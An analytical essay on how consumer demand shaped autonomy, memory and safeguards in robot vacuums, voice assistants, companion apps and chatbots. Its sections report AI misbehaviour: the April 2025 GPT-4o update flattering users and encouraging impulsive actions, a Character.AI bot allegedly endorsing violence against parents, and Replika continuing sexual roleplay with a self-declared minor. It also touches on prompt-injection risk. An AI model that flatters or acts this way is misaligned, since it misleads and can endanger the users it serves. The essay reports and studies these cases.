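The correction in step 3 is a weighted average. Suppose the wheel readings place the robot 3.00 metres from its dock, with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and the laser readings place it at 2.90 metres, with a typical error of 5 centimetres. The standard method weights each estimate by one over its squared error, so the laser estimate counts four times as much as the wheel estimate. The combined estimate is (3.00 + 4 × 2.90)/5 = 2.92 metres, with a typical error of about 4.5 centimetres, smaller than either estimate's error alone.

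### Why cleaning needs persistence and a self-model

The 2004 Roomba found its dock without a map by driving around until it picked up the dock's infrared beam, then following the beam in. This worked in a small flat, but a robot that started looking too late could run out of power under a bed. A robot with a map can plan a route to the dock and leave while it still has enough charge.

Resuming a job is more demanding. A large house can take more than one battery charge to clean, so the Roomba 980 would return to its dock, recharge, and continue where it had stopped. To do this, it had to store the map, the areas it had already cleaned, and the fact that the job was unfinished. Otherwise it would have started over and cleaned the same areas again. This is a simple form of persistence, in which the robot keeps a goal through an hour or two of charging.

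The robot also needs a simple self-model, consisting of its position, heading, battery level and body size. This doesn't require a personality or any knowledge of what a robot is. Size matters because a vacuum 35 centimetres wide can't get through a 30-centimetre gap between two chairs. The software commonly accounts for this by enlarging every obstacle on the map by the robot's radius, so that it can plan a route as if the robot were a single point.

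Some of the character robots had these abilities too. Later versions of the first Aibo could walk to their charger, and Kuri and Vector mapped their surroundings. They needed these abilities for much the same reason, since any battery-powered mobile robot has to return to its charger or be carried there. But robot vacuums put these abilities into tens of millions of homes, and their owners were paying for clean floors. The owners also accepted a lot of autonomy. A vacuum that runs on a schedule while everyone is at work is close to L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, although it can do only one thing.

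### Protections the robot needs to work

The first Roomba already had a bumper that detected collisions and infrared sensors on its underside that detected drops. When the robot reached a drop, it stopped and backed away. These sensors protected furniture and anyone at the bottom of the stairs, but they were also essential to the product, because without them the robot would have fallen down the stairs and owners would have returned it.

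A robot vacuum can clean perfectly well while leaking its owner's floor plan, so ordinary use does not reveal flaws in privacy or network security. Both became more important as vacuums acquired maps, cameras and internet connections.

The first big dispute was about maps. In July 2017, Reuters reported that Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and chief executive, hoped to sell maps of customers' homes to Amazon, Apple or Google. Reuters later corrected the story to say he hoped to share them for free with customers' consent, but many owners were already angry. Angle promised that iRobot would never sell their data. When the company connected its maps to Google's voice assistant in 2018, owners had to opt in. Public criticism had produced a firmer commitment before any map-sharing deal took effect, although owners still had to trust the company to keep it.

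The next problem was the privacy of people who tested robots during product development. In December 2022, *MIT Technology Review* revealed that photographs taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba J7 had ended up in private groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, whose contract workers labelled the objects in them so that future robots could recognise furniture and avoid cables, and some of the workers had posted them. iRobot said that the robots were not the version on sale and that the people using them had agreed to the recording. Some testers later told the magazine that they hadn't realised strangers would look at the pictures. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the supplier responsible.

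### The Ecovacs intrusions

On 24 May 2024, a Minnesota lawyer named Daniel Swenson heard odd noises from his Deebot X2, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. The app showed that a stranger was using the robot's camera and remote control. Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot, and a voice began shouting racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes two similar cases within days, including one in Los Angeles where someone used the robot to chase a dog. The total number of robots hacked is unknown.

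Ecovacs told Swenson that the attackers had probably used a password stolen from another website. The camera also required a four-digit PIN, but two security researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked it. The robot and the company's server did not, so anyone able to bypass the app could get past the PIN check. An attacker could also disable the sound meant to warn people when someone was watching. The researchers had told Ecovacs about the PIN problem before they made it public.

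The Ecovacs case is much stronger evidence than an ordinary delay between a feature and its safeguard. Researchers had tried to warn the company about security flaws six months before the intrusions, and checking a PIN on the server is a routine precaution. Even after the attacks, Ecovacs at first publicly dismissed the researchers' wider findings. Global News quotes a spokesperson as saying that users "do not need to worry excessively" and reports that the company didn't plan to fix the flaws.

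Buyers had no practical way to find this out. Sean Kelly, an Australian father of three, chose the X2 assuming the company's top model would have the best security. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) describes how reporters, with Kelly's permission, got into his robot and took photographs inside his home without entering the building. The X2 cost close to C$2,000 in Canada, so a high price evidently didn't guarantee good security.

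Ecovacs did change course, blocking the attacker's internet address, telling customers to change their passwords, and promising a security upgrade for the X2 in November 2024. It also said it had fixed the PIN flaw, though Giese told ABC News that the fix was inadequate. The Mozilla Foundation's undated review, *Ecovacs Deebot*, had marked the company down for having no programme for researchers to report bugs. By May 2025 Ecovacs was publishing researchers' findings. Its *Security Advisory* (2025) credits Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson with discovering flaws in the link between its robots and their docks, and lists the software versions that fix them. An attacker could have used these flaws to send the robots malicious updates, according to *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a notice from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency.

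It isn't clear what forced the change. The bad publicity is an obvious possible cause, but the law was also changing. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of internet-connected products to tell people how to report security flaws. There is little sign that customers forced the change by leaving. Ecovacs' revenue grew by about 7 percent in 2024, but this is weak evidence because the intrusions became widely known only in October and many of its customers are in China.

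### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot's revenue fell from $1,183 million in 2022 to $891 million in 2023 and about $682 million in 2024. It filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured most of its vacuums, took over the whole business the following month, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. Shareholders lost everything. Owners did better, since iRobot (2025) said that its app and product support would continue, which spared them what had happened to Jibo's customers.

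The market itself was growing. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) shows consumer robot sales rising by 16 percent in 2024 for companies from Europe and from the Asia-Pacific region, and falling by 1 percent for those from the Americas, because they had lost market share in robot vacuums. Sales accelerated in 2025. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold that year, up 37 percent. (The federation surveys a different sample of companies each year, and warns against comparing totals from different reports.)

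iRobot still had about 42 percent of the American market and 65 percent of the Japanese market in 2024, but keeping customers had become expensive. Wong says the company cut its prices relative to its production costs and paid to develop upgrades, including laser sensing, which Neato had been selling since 2010. These changes revived demand but hurt profits. iRobot had also been slow to combine vacuuming with mopping. It launched its first robot that did both in late 2022, years after some of its Chinese rivals, and its annual report acknowledges how popular such robots had become.

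In *'It's a cage match'* (Rogelberg, 2025), Angle mostly blames competition, pointing to Chinese rivals whose home market favoured domestic brands. The failed sale to Amazon also contributed. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in August 2022, but gave up in January 2024 when competition regulators opposed the deal. While it waited, iRobot borrowed $200 million and cut its spending on marketing and engineering. It still owed about $190 million on the loan when it went bankrupt. Tariffs probably mattered less than some coverage suggested. Cyprus Mail's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection in the US* (2025) mentions a 46 percent tariff on imports from Vietnam, but Wong explains in her declaration that the rate in force was 20 percent. She estimates that tariffs added more than $23 million to iRobot's costs in 2025, which is about 3 percent of the previous year's revenue.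 iRobot had already been losing market share for years.

Privacy plays little part in any of these explanations. iRobot's annual report lists features, cost, ease of use, reliability and reputation among the main things robot makers compete on, but not privacy or security. Reputation could cover both, and the report discusses privacy elsewhere as a matter of legal compliance. There is also no good evidence that iRobot lost customers by being more careful about privacy than its rivals. Rivals' robots were often cheaper and also mopped the floor, which is enough to explain why people bought them.

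## Voice assistants with many skills and little autonomy, 2011 to 2026

Unlike robot vacuums, which did one job with very little supervision, voice assistants could do thousands of things, but nearly always one at a time and only on request. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, Amazon launched Alexa on its Echo speaker in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. Google reported more than 500 million monthly users for its assistant by 2020, and Amazon reported 600 million Alexa devices in early 2025. Yet for most of this time all three assistants stayed at L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user directs everything.

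This makes them a good test of demand pull, because the companies had huge audiences, years of usage data and plenty of money. The idea of a more autonomous assistant also already existed. Siri was an independent app before Apple bought it in 2010, and it connected to about 40 web services and could reserve a restaurant table or order a taxi. Apple dropped most of those connections from its first iPhone version.

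### The skills race

Amazon opened Alexa to outside programmers in 2015 and called their voice apps "skills". *Just ASK* (2017), a paper by the system's engineers, explains that software teams wanted voice features much faster than Amazon's language experts could build them. Amazon therefore made a kit that let programmers add features themselves, first inside the company and then outside it. Google and Microsoft copied the approach within a year of the kit's launch. Alexa had over 25,000 skills by November 2017.

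Google and Amazon advertised how many skills their assistants had. Google announced more than a million "Actions" in 2018, counting its own built-in commands, and Amazon announced 100,000 skills in 2019. Few skills kept an audience. VoiceLabs, a company that measured voice apps, reported in early 2017 that 69 percent of Alexa skills had no more than one customer review, and that a new user had only a 3 percent chance of still using a skill in the second week. Users usually had to remember a skill's name to open it. Google closed its platform for outside developers' Actions in 2023.

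A high skill count made an assistant look more capable to someone choosing a speaker, without making the assistant more autonomous. In the feature fatigue studies, long feature lists similarly made products look more capable to students.

### Music, timers and weather

The best evidence on use comes from logs that owners shared. *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari et al., 2019) analysed 193,665 commands to 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 to 88 Google Home devices. People mostly played music, searched for information and controlled household devices such as lights. In Voicebot's *Smart speaker owners agree that questions, music and weather are killer apps* (2019), more than 80 percent of the American owners surveyed had tried each of those three uses. Bloomberg reported in 2021, from internal Amazon documents, that most Alexa users stuck to music, timers and lights, and found half the features they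 would ever use within three hours.

Children were an exception. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), a study of long-term use by families, found that children mostly made small talk with the speaker and told it how they felt, while adults used it for music and home automation.

The adults' habits didn't earn Amazon much. The company had hoped that owners would shop by voice, but The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2 percent had done so that year, and that about 90 percent of those hadn't tried it again. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, though not all of that was due to Alexa, since the business also includes products such as Kindle readers and Fire TV. Amazon kept investing for years despite its own usage data, presumably because it expected demand to appear later.

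Usage logs are weak evidence that buyers didn't want autonomy, because they are biased towards whatever a product already does well. Someone who asks a speaker to organise a holiday and gets an apology probably won't ask again, so their later logs will mostly contain requests the speaker can handle, such as playing music.

Facebook came closer to a fair test of whether people wanted open-ended help. From 2015 to early 2018, a few thousand people in California could use M, an assistant in its Messenger app, and human staff did whatever the software couldn't. Users could ask it to buy gifts, make travel arrangements or call their cable company. The software reportedly never handled more than about 30 percent of requests by itself, and paying people to do the rest made M too expensive to offer widely. M's users did want open-ended help, at least when it was free. The trial didn't show whether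 they would have paid enough to cover its cost, a question that Mowery and Rosenberg thought demand-pull studies neglected.

### Intents and slots

Facebook needed staff because of how voice assistants worked before language models. A request such as "set a pasta timer for ten minutes" went through five steps:

1. A small program on the speaker listened for the wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detected a match, the speaker began sending audio to the company's servers.
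2. Speech recognition software turned the audio into text.
3. A classifier compared the text with a fixed list of intents, which are the things the assistant can do. It estimated the probability of each intent given the words, and picked the highest. Here it might give 0.96 to setting a timer and 0.03 to setting an alarm. If no intent scored high enough, the assistant apologised.
4. The software filled the intent's slots, which are the details it needs. The timer's name is "pasta" and its duration is ten minutes.
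5. A program written for that one intent started the timer, and the speaker read out a reply.

The design is fast and predictable, but programmers have to write both the list of intents and the code behind each one. If a user asked for a plumber who is free on Thursday and cheaper than the last one, the assistant would have to look up the old bill, search for plumbers, contact several, wait for answers and compare them. No single intent covers this, and the system has no component that can break a request into steps. Programmers can't write every combination in advance, because 100 intents can form 100 million sequences of four.

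Adding skills to voice assistants did not remove the need to specify each sequence of actions in advance. A language model can remove it by choosing one action, reading the result, and then choosing the next. Until such models became good enough, consumer demand could lead companies to improve features like timers but not to deliver a dependable agent. This is strong evidence for technology push, at least as an explanation of when autonomy became possible.

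### Acting without being asked

Companies did sell some autonomy within narrow limits. Amazon announced Alexa Hunches in 2018. If an owner usually turned off the kitchen light at bedtime but forgot one night, Alexa would mention it when the owner said good night and offer to turn it off. From 2021, owners could let Alexa do this without asking first. Requiring owners to opt in was reasonable protection, since turning off a kitchen light by mistake does little harm. Owners were less fond of the suggestions Alexa added after answering a question, and shared tips online for stopping them.

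Google went further with Duplex. In a May 2018 demonstration, Google Assistant phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a convincingly human voice. Critics objected that the person answering did not know they were talking to a machine. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and it did when the feature reached customers later that year. Public criticism therefore led to a safeguard before release, even though it protected the people answering the calls rather than Google's customers. Duplex could handle only a few kinds of call, and in 2019 Google told the New York Times that human callers still started about a quarter of them.

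### Codes, recordings and children's data

Other protections came later, or existed early but did little. In January 2017, a six-year-old in Dallas talked to her family's Echo about a dollhouse and cookies, and Amazon delivered both. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the story on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Amazon already offered a four-digit purchase code that would have prevented this, but it left voice purchasing on and the code off by default. The girl's mother set a code after the delivery. Amazon was counting on revenue from voice shopping, so it had a reason not to make ordering harder.

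Owners had no such warning about who heard their recordings. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people working for Amazon listened to Alexa recordings to improve its speech recognition. By the end of July, other news organisations had found contractors doing the same for Google and Apple. Contractors reviewing Siri recordings had heard medical appointments and couples having sex, often after a noise other than the wake phrase had triggered the assistant.

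All three companies changed their practices within months of journalists exposing the human review. Amazon let owners opt out, while Apple apologised and limited review to people who opted in. By then Siri had been available for nearly eight years.

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete inactive children's accounts to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete all of the data when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law.

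Amazon also withdrew a protection in March 2025, when it stopped letting owners of some Echo models have their requests processed on the device instead of sending the recordings to Amazon. The company said that its new AI features needed the computing power of its servers, and that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers had used the option. Here a new capability did displace a safeguard, which was easy to drop because customers had shown so little interest in it.

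### Alexa+

Those new features were part of Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on language models. Amazon announced it in February 2025, at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime subscription, and gradually extended access. Alexa+ can make restaurant reservations, remember preferences, and work through a website to arrange a repair. These abilities take it well beyond L1 for some tasks. Meanwhile, Google began replacing Assistant with its Gemini models.

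Use of Alexa+ appears to have grown. Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, reports that Alexa+ is free on every Fire TV device in the United States and that the volume of conversation has nearly doubled. Viewers may pick the top result more often because the suggestions are better, but they are also leaving more of the choice to Amazon. These figures don't show how many people would pay for the new abilities, because Amazon gives them away to most users. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, notes that by October 2026 every Prime member could have Alexa+ at no extra charge.

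Amazon also has some control over which agents its customers can choose. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company kept a rival agent out of its shop while promoting its own. If Amazon's assistant comes to dominate shopping there, customers' preferences will only partly explain why.

### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024, Apple promised a more personal Siri that could search a user's messages and email and act inside apps. Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* notes that Apple was already showing the feature in celebrity advertisements for its flagship iPhones. In March 2025, Apple postponed it, explaining only that the work would take longer than expected. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) prints the official statement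 in full.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained more fully in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that the company had a working first version but could not make it reliable enough for customers, and had to move to a second design. Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a report of a leaked internal meeting where a Siri executive said the features worked between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time. Even at 80 percent, someone who made five such requests a day would see about one fail.

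In *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison guessed that Apple had another reason for the delay, which was worry about prompt injection. The new Siri would read messages from strangers while having access to private data and the power to act. Apple never gave this as a reason, and the reliability problem is enough to explain the delay.

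Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, to the public as an English-language beta on 14 September 2026 (Apple, 2026). At launch it was unavailable in China, and on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. It can find a hotel confirmation in an old email, answer questions about what is on the screen, draft messages and edit photos. Despite the two extra years Apple took, the assistant has fairly little autonomy. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) describes it as mainly a tool for gathering information, and quotes Federighi as saying it was "very early days" for agents that work on long tasks. Viticci's *iOS and iPadOS 27* (2026) likewise finds that Siri AI has very little in common with other companies' agents.

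Apple did ship protections at the same time. Its developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) explains how Siri's confirmation step works. Each type of action has a risk rating based on what it could do, such as delete photos or send data to someone else. Before Siri runs an action, the system combines this rating with the current circumstances and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. Developers can also require the user to unlock the phone first. Asking only about risky actions should reduce the habitual clicking that worried Microsoft about Vista.

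An Apple engineer quoted by Nonstrict says the team worked on these defences while developing Siri AI, so Apple acted before a scandal or a court forced it to. How well the defences work is less certain. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted before the release that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in ordinary use.

The delay brought Apple bad publicity and a lawsuit from customers who accused it of false advertising, but there is no sign that it hurt overall sales. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year to 26 September 2026, about 15 percent more than the year before. iPhone revenue in the final quarter rose 17.5 percent to $57.6 billion (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that the iPhone had its best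 year in every region where Apple sells. Apple earned nearly all of this revenue before Siri AI became available, twelve days before the end of the year.

Apple might have sold even more phones with a better assistant, and because it had raised prices, its revenue is an imperfect guide to how many people bought one. Its customers also choose phones for many other reasons and find switching inconvenient. Still, Apple could wait two years, which a start-up whose only product was an assistant could hardly have done. This suggests that demand for an autonomous assistant was not yet strong enough to make many iPhone owners leave.

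## Companion apps and chatbots, 2017 to 2026

Companion apps do little except talk. Replika, which the American company Luka opened to the public in 2017, gives each user a chatbot friend whose name and appearance they choose. Character.AI opened in 2022 and lets people write their own characters or talk to ones others have written. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) puts Replika's active users at 2.5 million and Character.AI's at 28 million.

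Since these apps couldn't do chores, their customers were mostly paying for a character. Basic chat on Replika was free. For $19.99 a month, users could make the chatbot their partner or spouse and talk to it by voice, and they could pay extra to adjust its personality. About half of them had a romantic relationship with it. Of all markets, this was the one where people were most likely to pay for persistence and a stable character.

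### Replika's change of behaviour

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could get sexual content from the app. Luka, Replika's maker, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic roleplay, a subscriber feature, in every country without telling users. Chatbots that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

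De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit's Replika communities in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotions in the posts and searched the posts for particular words.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
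| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The mood of the posts hadn't worsened in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so this change very probably caused the decline. The mental health figures are less reliable because they rest on 67 posts, and distressed people may have been more likely to post. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Only 65 expressed sadness, but 60 of the 100 linked it to changes in the writer's Replika.

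To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them. On a 100-point scale, their average score for mourning was 51, compared with 8 for people who read that nothing had changed. When the company in the story also offered to restore the old companion, mourning fell to 39. (The same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspicious.)

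An experiment with 302 other users tested how people react to improvements in a companion. Better language skills raised mourning only slightly, from 14 to 21, but made people much more likely to feel that their original companion had gone. Mourning rose to 40 when the more capable companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them.

These were reactions to imaginary updates, and the paper's two surveys were of people who were already devoted. In one, 101 users from Replika forums felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet. They did not expect to be more disappointed at losing it than at losing their favourite app, which suggests that the loss would feel different from losing a useful product,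 not just worse.

Some customers did not want the feature that Luka removed. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, found 23 users who complained about the app's roleplay. In some reports, sexual roleplay continued after a user had said they were a minor. Another reviewer complained that the app couldn't recall conversations from a short period of use.

Luka added the protection only after Italy's regulator intervened, just over five years after launch, and applied it so broadly that it upset adults the regulator hadn't been trying to protect. Luka then reversed part of it under pressure from users. Age checks alone would have addressed the complaint about children more precisely, but Luka was slow to get them right. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million and found that the company's age checks still had flaws.

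### The allegations against Character.AI

Character.AI allowed users as young as 13. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and had failed to protect children from sexual conversations or to respond properly when her son mentioned suicide. Two Texas families sued in December. One said a chatbot had told their 17-year-old that it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time.

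Character.AI began showing users information about a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases, and built a more restricted model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a large concession, although the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

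Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which had held off releasing one partly over safety concerns. They could have foreseen that a lifelike character would strongly affect some users, and age limits were already a familiar idea. The company still took three years to bar minors from open-ended chat, and did so under pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

### How a chatbot remembers

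General chatbots such as ChatGPT started with less character and almost no memory. A language model doesn't learn from a conversation while it is having it. It works out each reply from the text in front of it, so anything it is to "remember" from last month has to be in that text. Companies achieve this in a few steps:

1. The software saves notes. If a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, ChatGPT can call a small tool that stores this as a sentence.
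2. It may also search past chats. When a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to continue an earlier project, the software looks for related passages in old conversations and retrieves them.
3. Some systems keep a running summary of the user as well, and revise it as new conversations come in.
4. The software inserts the notes, passages or summary into the prompt, next to the user's new message. The model then reads everything together, as if the user had just typed it all.

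Simon Willison saw the last step when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he hadn't mentioned in that chat. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes how he got the chatbot to print its summary of him. The summary covered his programming interests, cooking and fondness for pelicans, and rated a quarter of his recent messages as good interactions.

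Memory spread through the main chatbots in less than two years.

| Date | Chatbot | What it could now use | Controls released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT, small test | Saved notes | Off switch, a list of notes to delete, temporary chats |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT, free and paid | Saved notes | A notice when ChatGPT updates its notes |
| February 2025 | Gemini, paid | Relevant past chats | Deletion of past chats, off switch |
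| April 2025 | ChatGPT, paid | All past chats | A separate off switch for past chats |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT, free | Recent chats | The same off switch |
| August 2025 | Gemini, more widely | Preferences learned from past chats | Off switch, temporary chats |
| August to October 2025 | Claude, paid | Past chats on request, then automatic memory | Off switch, incognito chats |

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) records the dates for ChatGPT's memory feature and attributes the September 2024 notices to feedback from the test. Citron (2025) announced Google's first version in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, exactly a year after that test began. Six months later, Gemini was learning from past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Anthropic offered memory to businesses first,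 as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported, and then to individual subscribers, as BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* reported.

Chatbot memory arrived with privacy protection in place, unlike robot vacuums or Alexa's recordings. The companies may have learned from earlier privacy scandals, or expected questions from European regulators. But an off switch protects only people who think to use it, and few users decide what goes into memory.

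*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories in ChatGPT data donated by 80 people, who had obtained it under European privacy law. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few indirect ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, a little over 95 percent, in 7,051 memory updates.

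OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless users asked it to. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories ChatGPT had saved about 35 percent of their participants. About half of all memories described something psychological, such as a fear of failing at work. These shares are approximate, because another AI model labelled the memories and agreed with human checkers only 74 percent of the time, but the safeguard clearly didn't always work.

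The April 2025 upgrade also took some control away. Willison had been able to read ChatGPT's notes and delete the ones he disliked, but there was no page where he could edit the new summary that fed into his chats. He could only turn the feature off or archive individual chats. He asked for memory that stayed inside a single project, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

By autumn 2026, ChatGPT could also draw on a user's files and email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an editable summary and a list of sources under some replies, though either may be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default saves nothing about health, religion or politics, and it never saves information such as government ID numbers, even on request. Deleting a conversation with either chatbot can leave behind the memories made from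 it, which many users probably don't expect.

None of this establishes how much people wanted memory. OpenAI's and Google's announcements include no figures for how many users kept it on, and such figures would be hard to interpret because it was on by default. Replika's reviewers did complain when memory was missing, and Willison notes that most people assumed chatbots could already remember.

### The flattering update of April 2025

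GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In the model's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update went so wrong that OpenAI published two accounts of it, making it the best-documented case of product iteration selecting a harmful trait.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

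A small invented example shows how such a signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and has a 50 percent chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores only 0.6 on quality but has a 90 percent chance. If user ratings have weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

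Frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below one-third. Above that, training makes the model more flattering, even though nobody at the company wanted flattery and every rating was sincere. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its actual weights, but it believes its new signals similarly weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

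The update then had to pass several reviews. It generally scored well on prepared tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Because its release process had no test for sycophancy, OpenAI had only these testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

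The release began on Thursday, 24 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User approval pushed the model towards flattery, first in training and then in the decision to release it. The method used earlier for grocery assistants can understate how much customers shape a product in this way. It would attribute the whole change to designers because nobody had switched to a different product, even though users' ratings had guided those designers.

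Besides using the ratings, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data. It suspects that several changes, each of which looked good alone, combined to cause the problem, though it called this an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback. That fits the feature fatigue studies, where people valued a product differently after using it, though here even a few days of use were too short to reveal the problem.

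OpenAI also meets most of the test for an avoidable delay. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and it had researchers working on related problems, but it hadn't made any of this part of the release process. To its credit, it withdrew the update within four days, without intervention from a court or regulator. Public ridicule helped, and it may have worked better than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users may enjoy being praised for a bad idea, while a stranger who sees the screenshot notices the problem at once.

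### Losing GPT-4o, twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed some attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people had named their chatbot and felt it couldn't survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others objected mainly to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also demanded users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that barely mentioned losing a choice.

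These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people perform for an audience on social media. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a larger collection of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 31 percent mentioned its style and the quality of its answers. Only 11 percent mentioned personal help or a shared history, the category where most appeals to memory would appear. The protesters seem to have cared more about the character than about what it had stored on them, although the two often went together. Wu's collection includes only posts from people using the protest's hashtag, and a model from the GPT-4o family sorted them.

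The character may not have changed in the way users thought. They called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and rejected it. If that is right, users were reacting to differences in style or to the change itself. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, even an improvement made a companion seem like someone else.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. That figure understates its appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and everyone else had to select it by hand. Even so, 0.1 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user revolt before the retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality,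 but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

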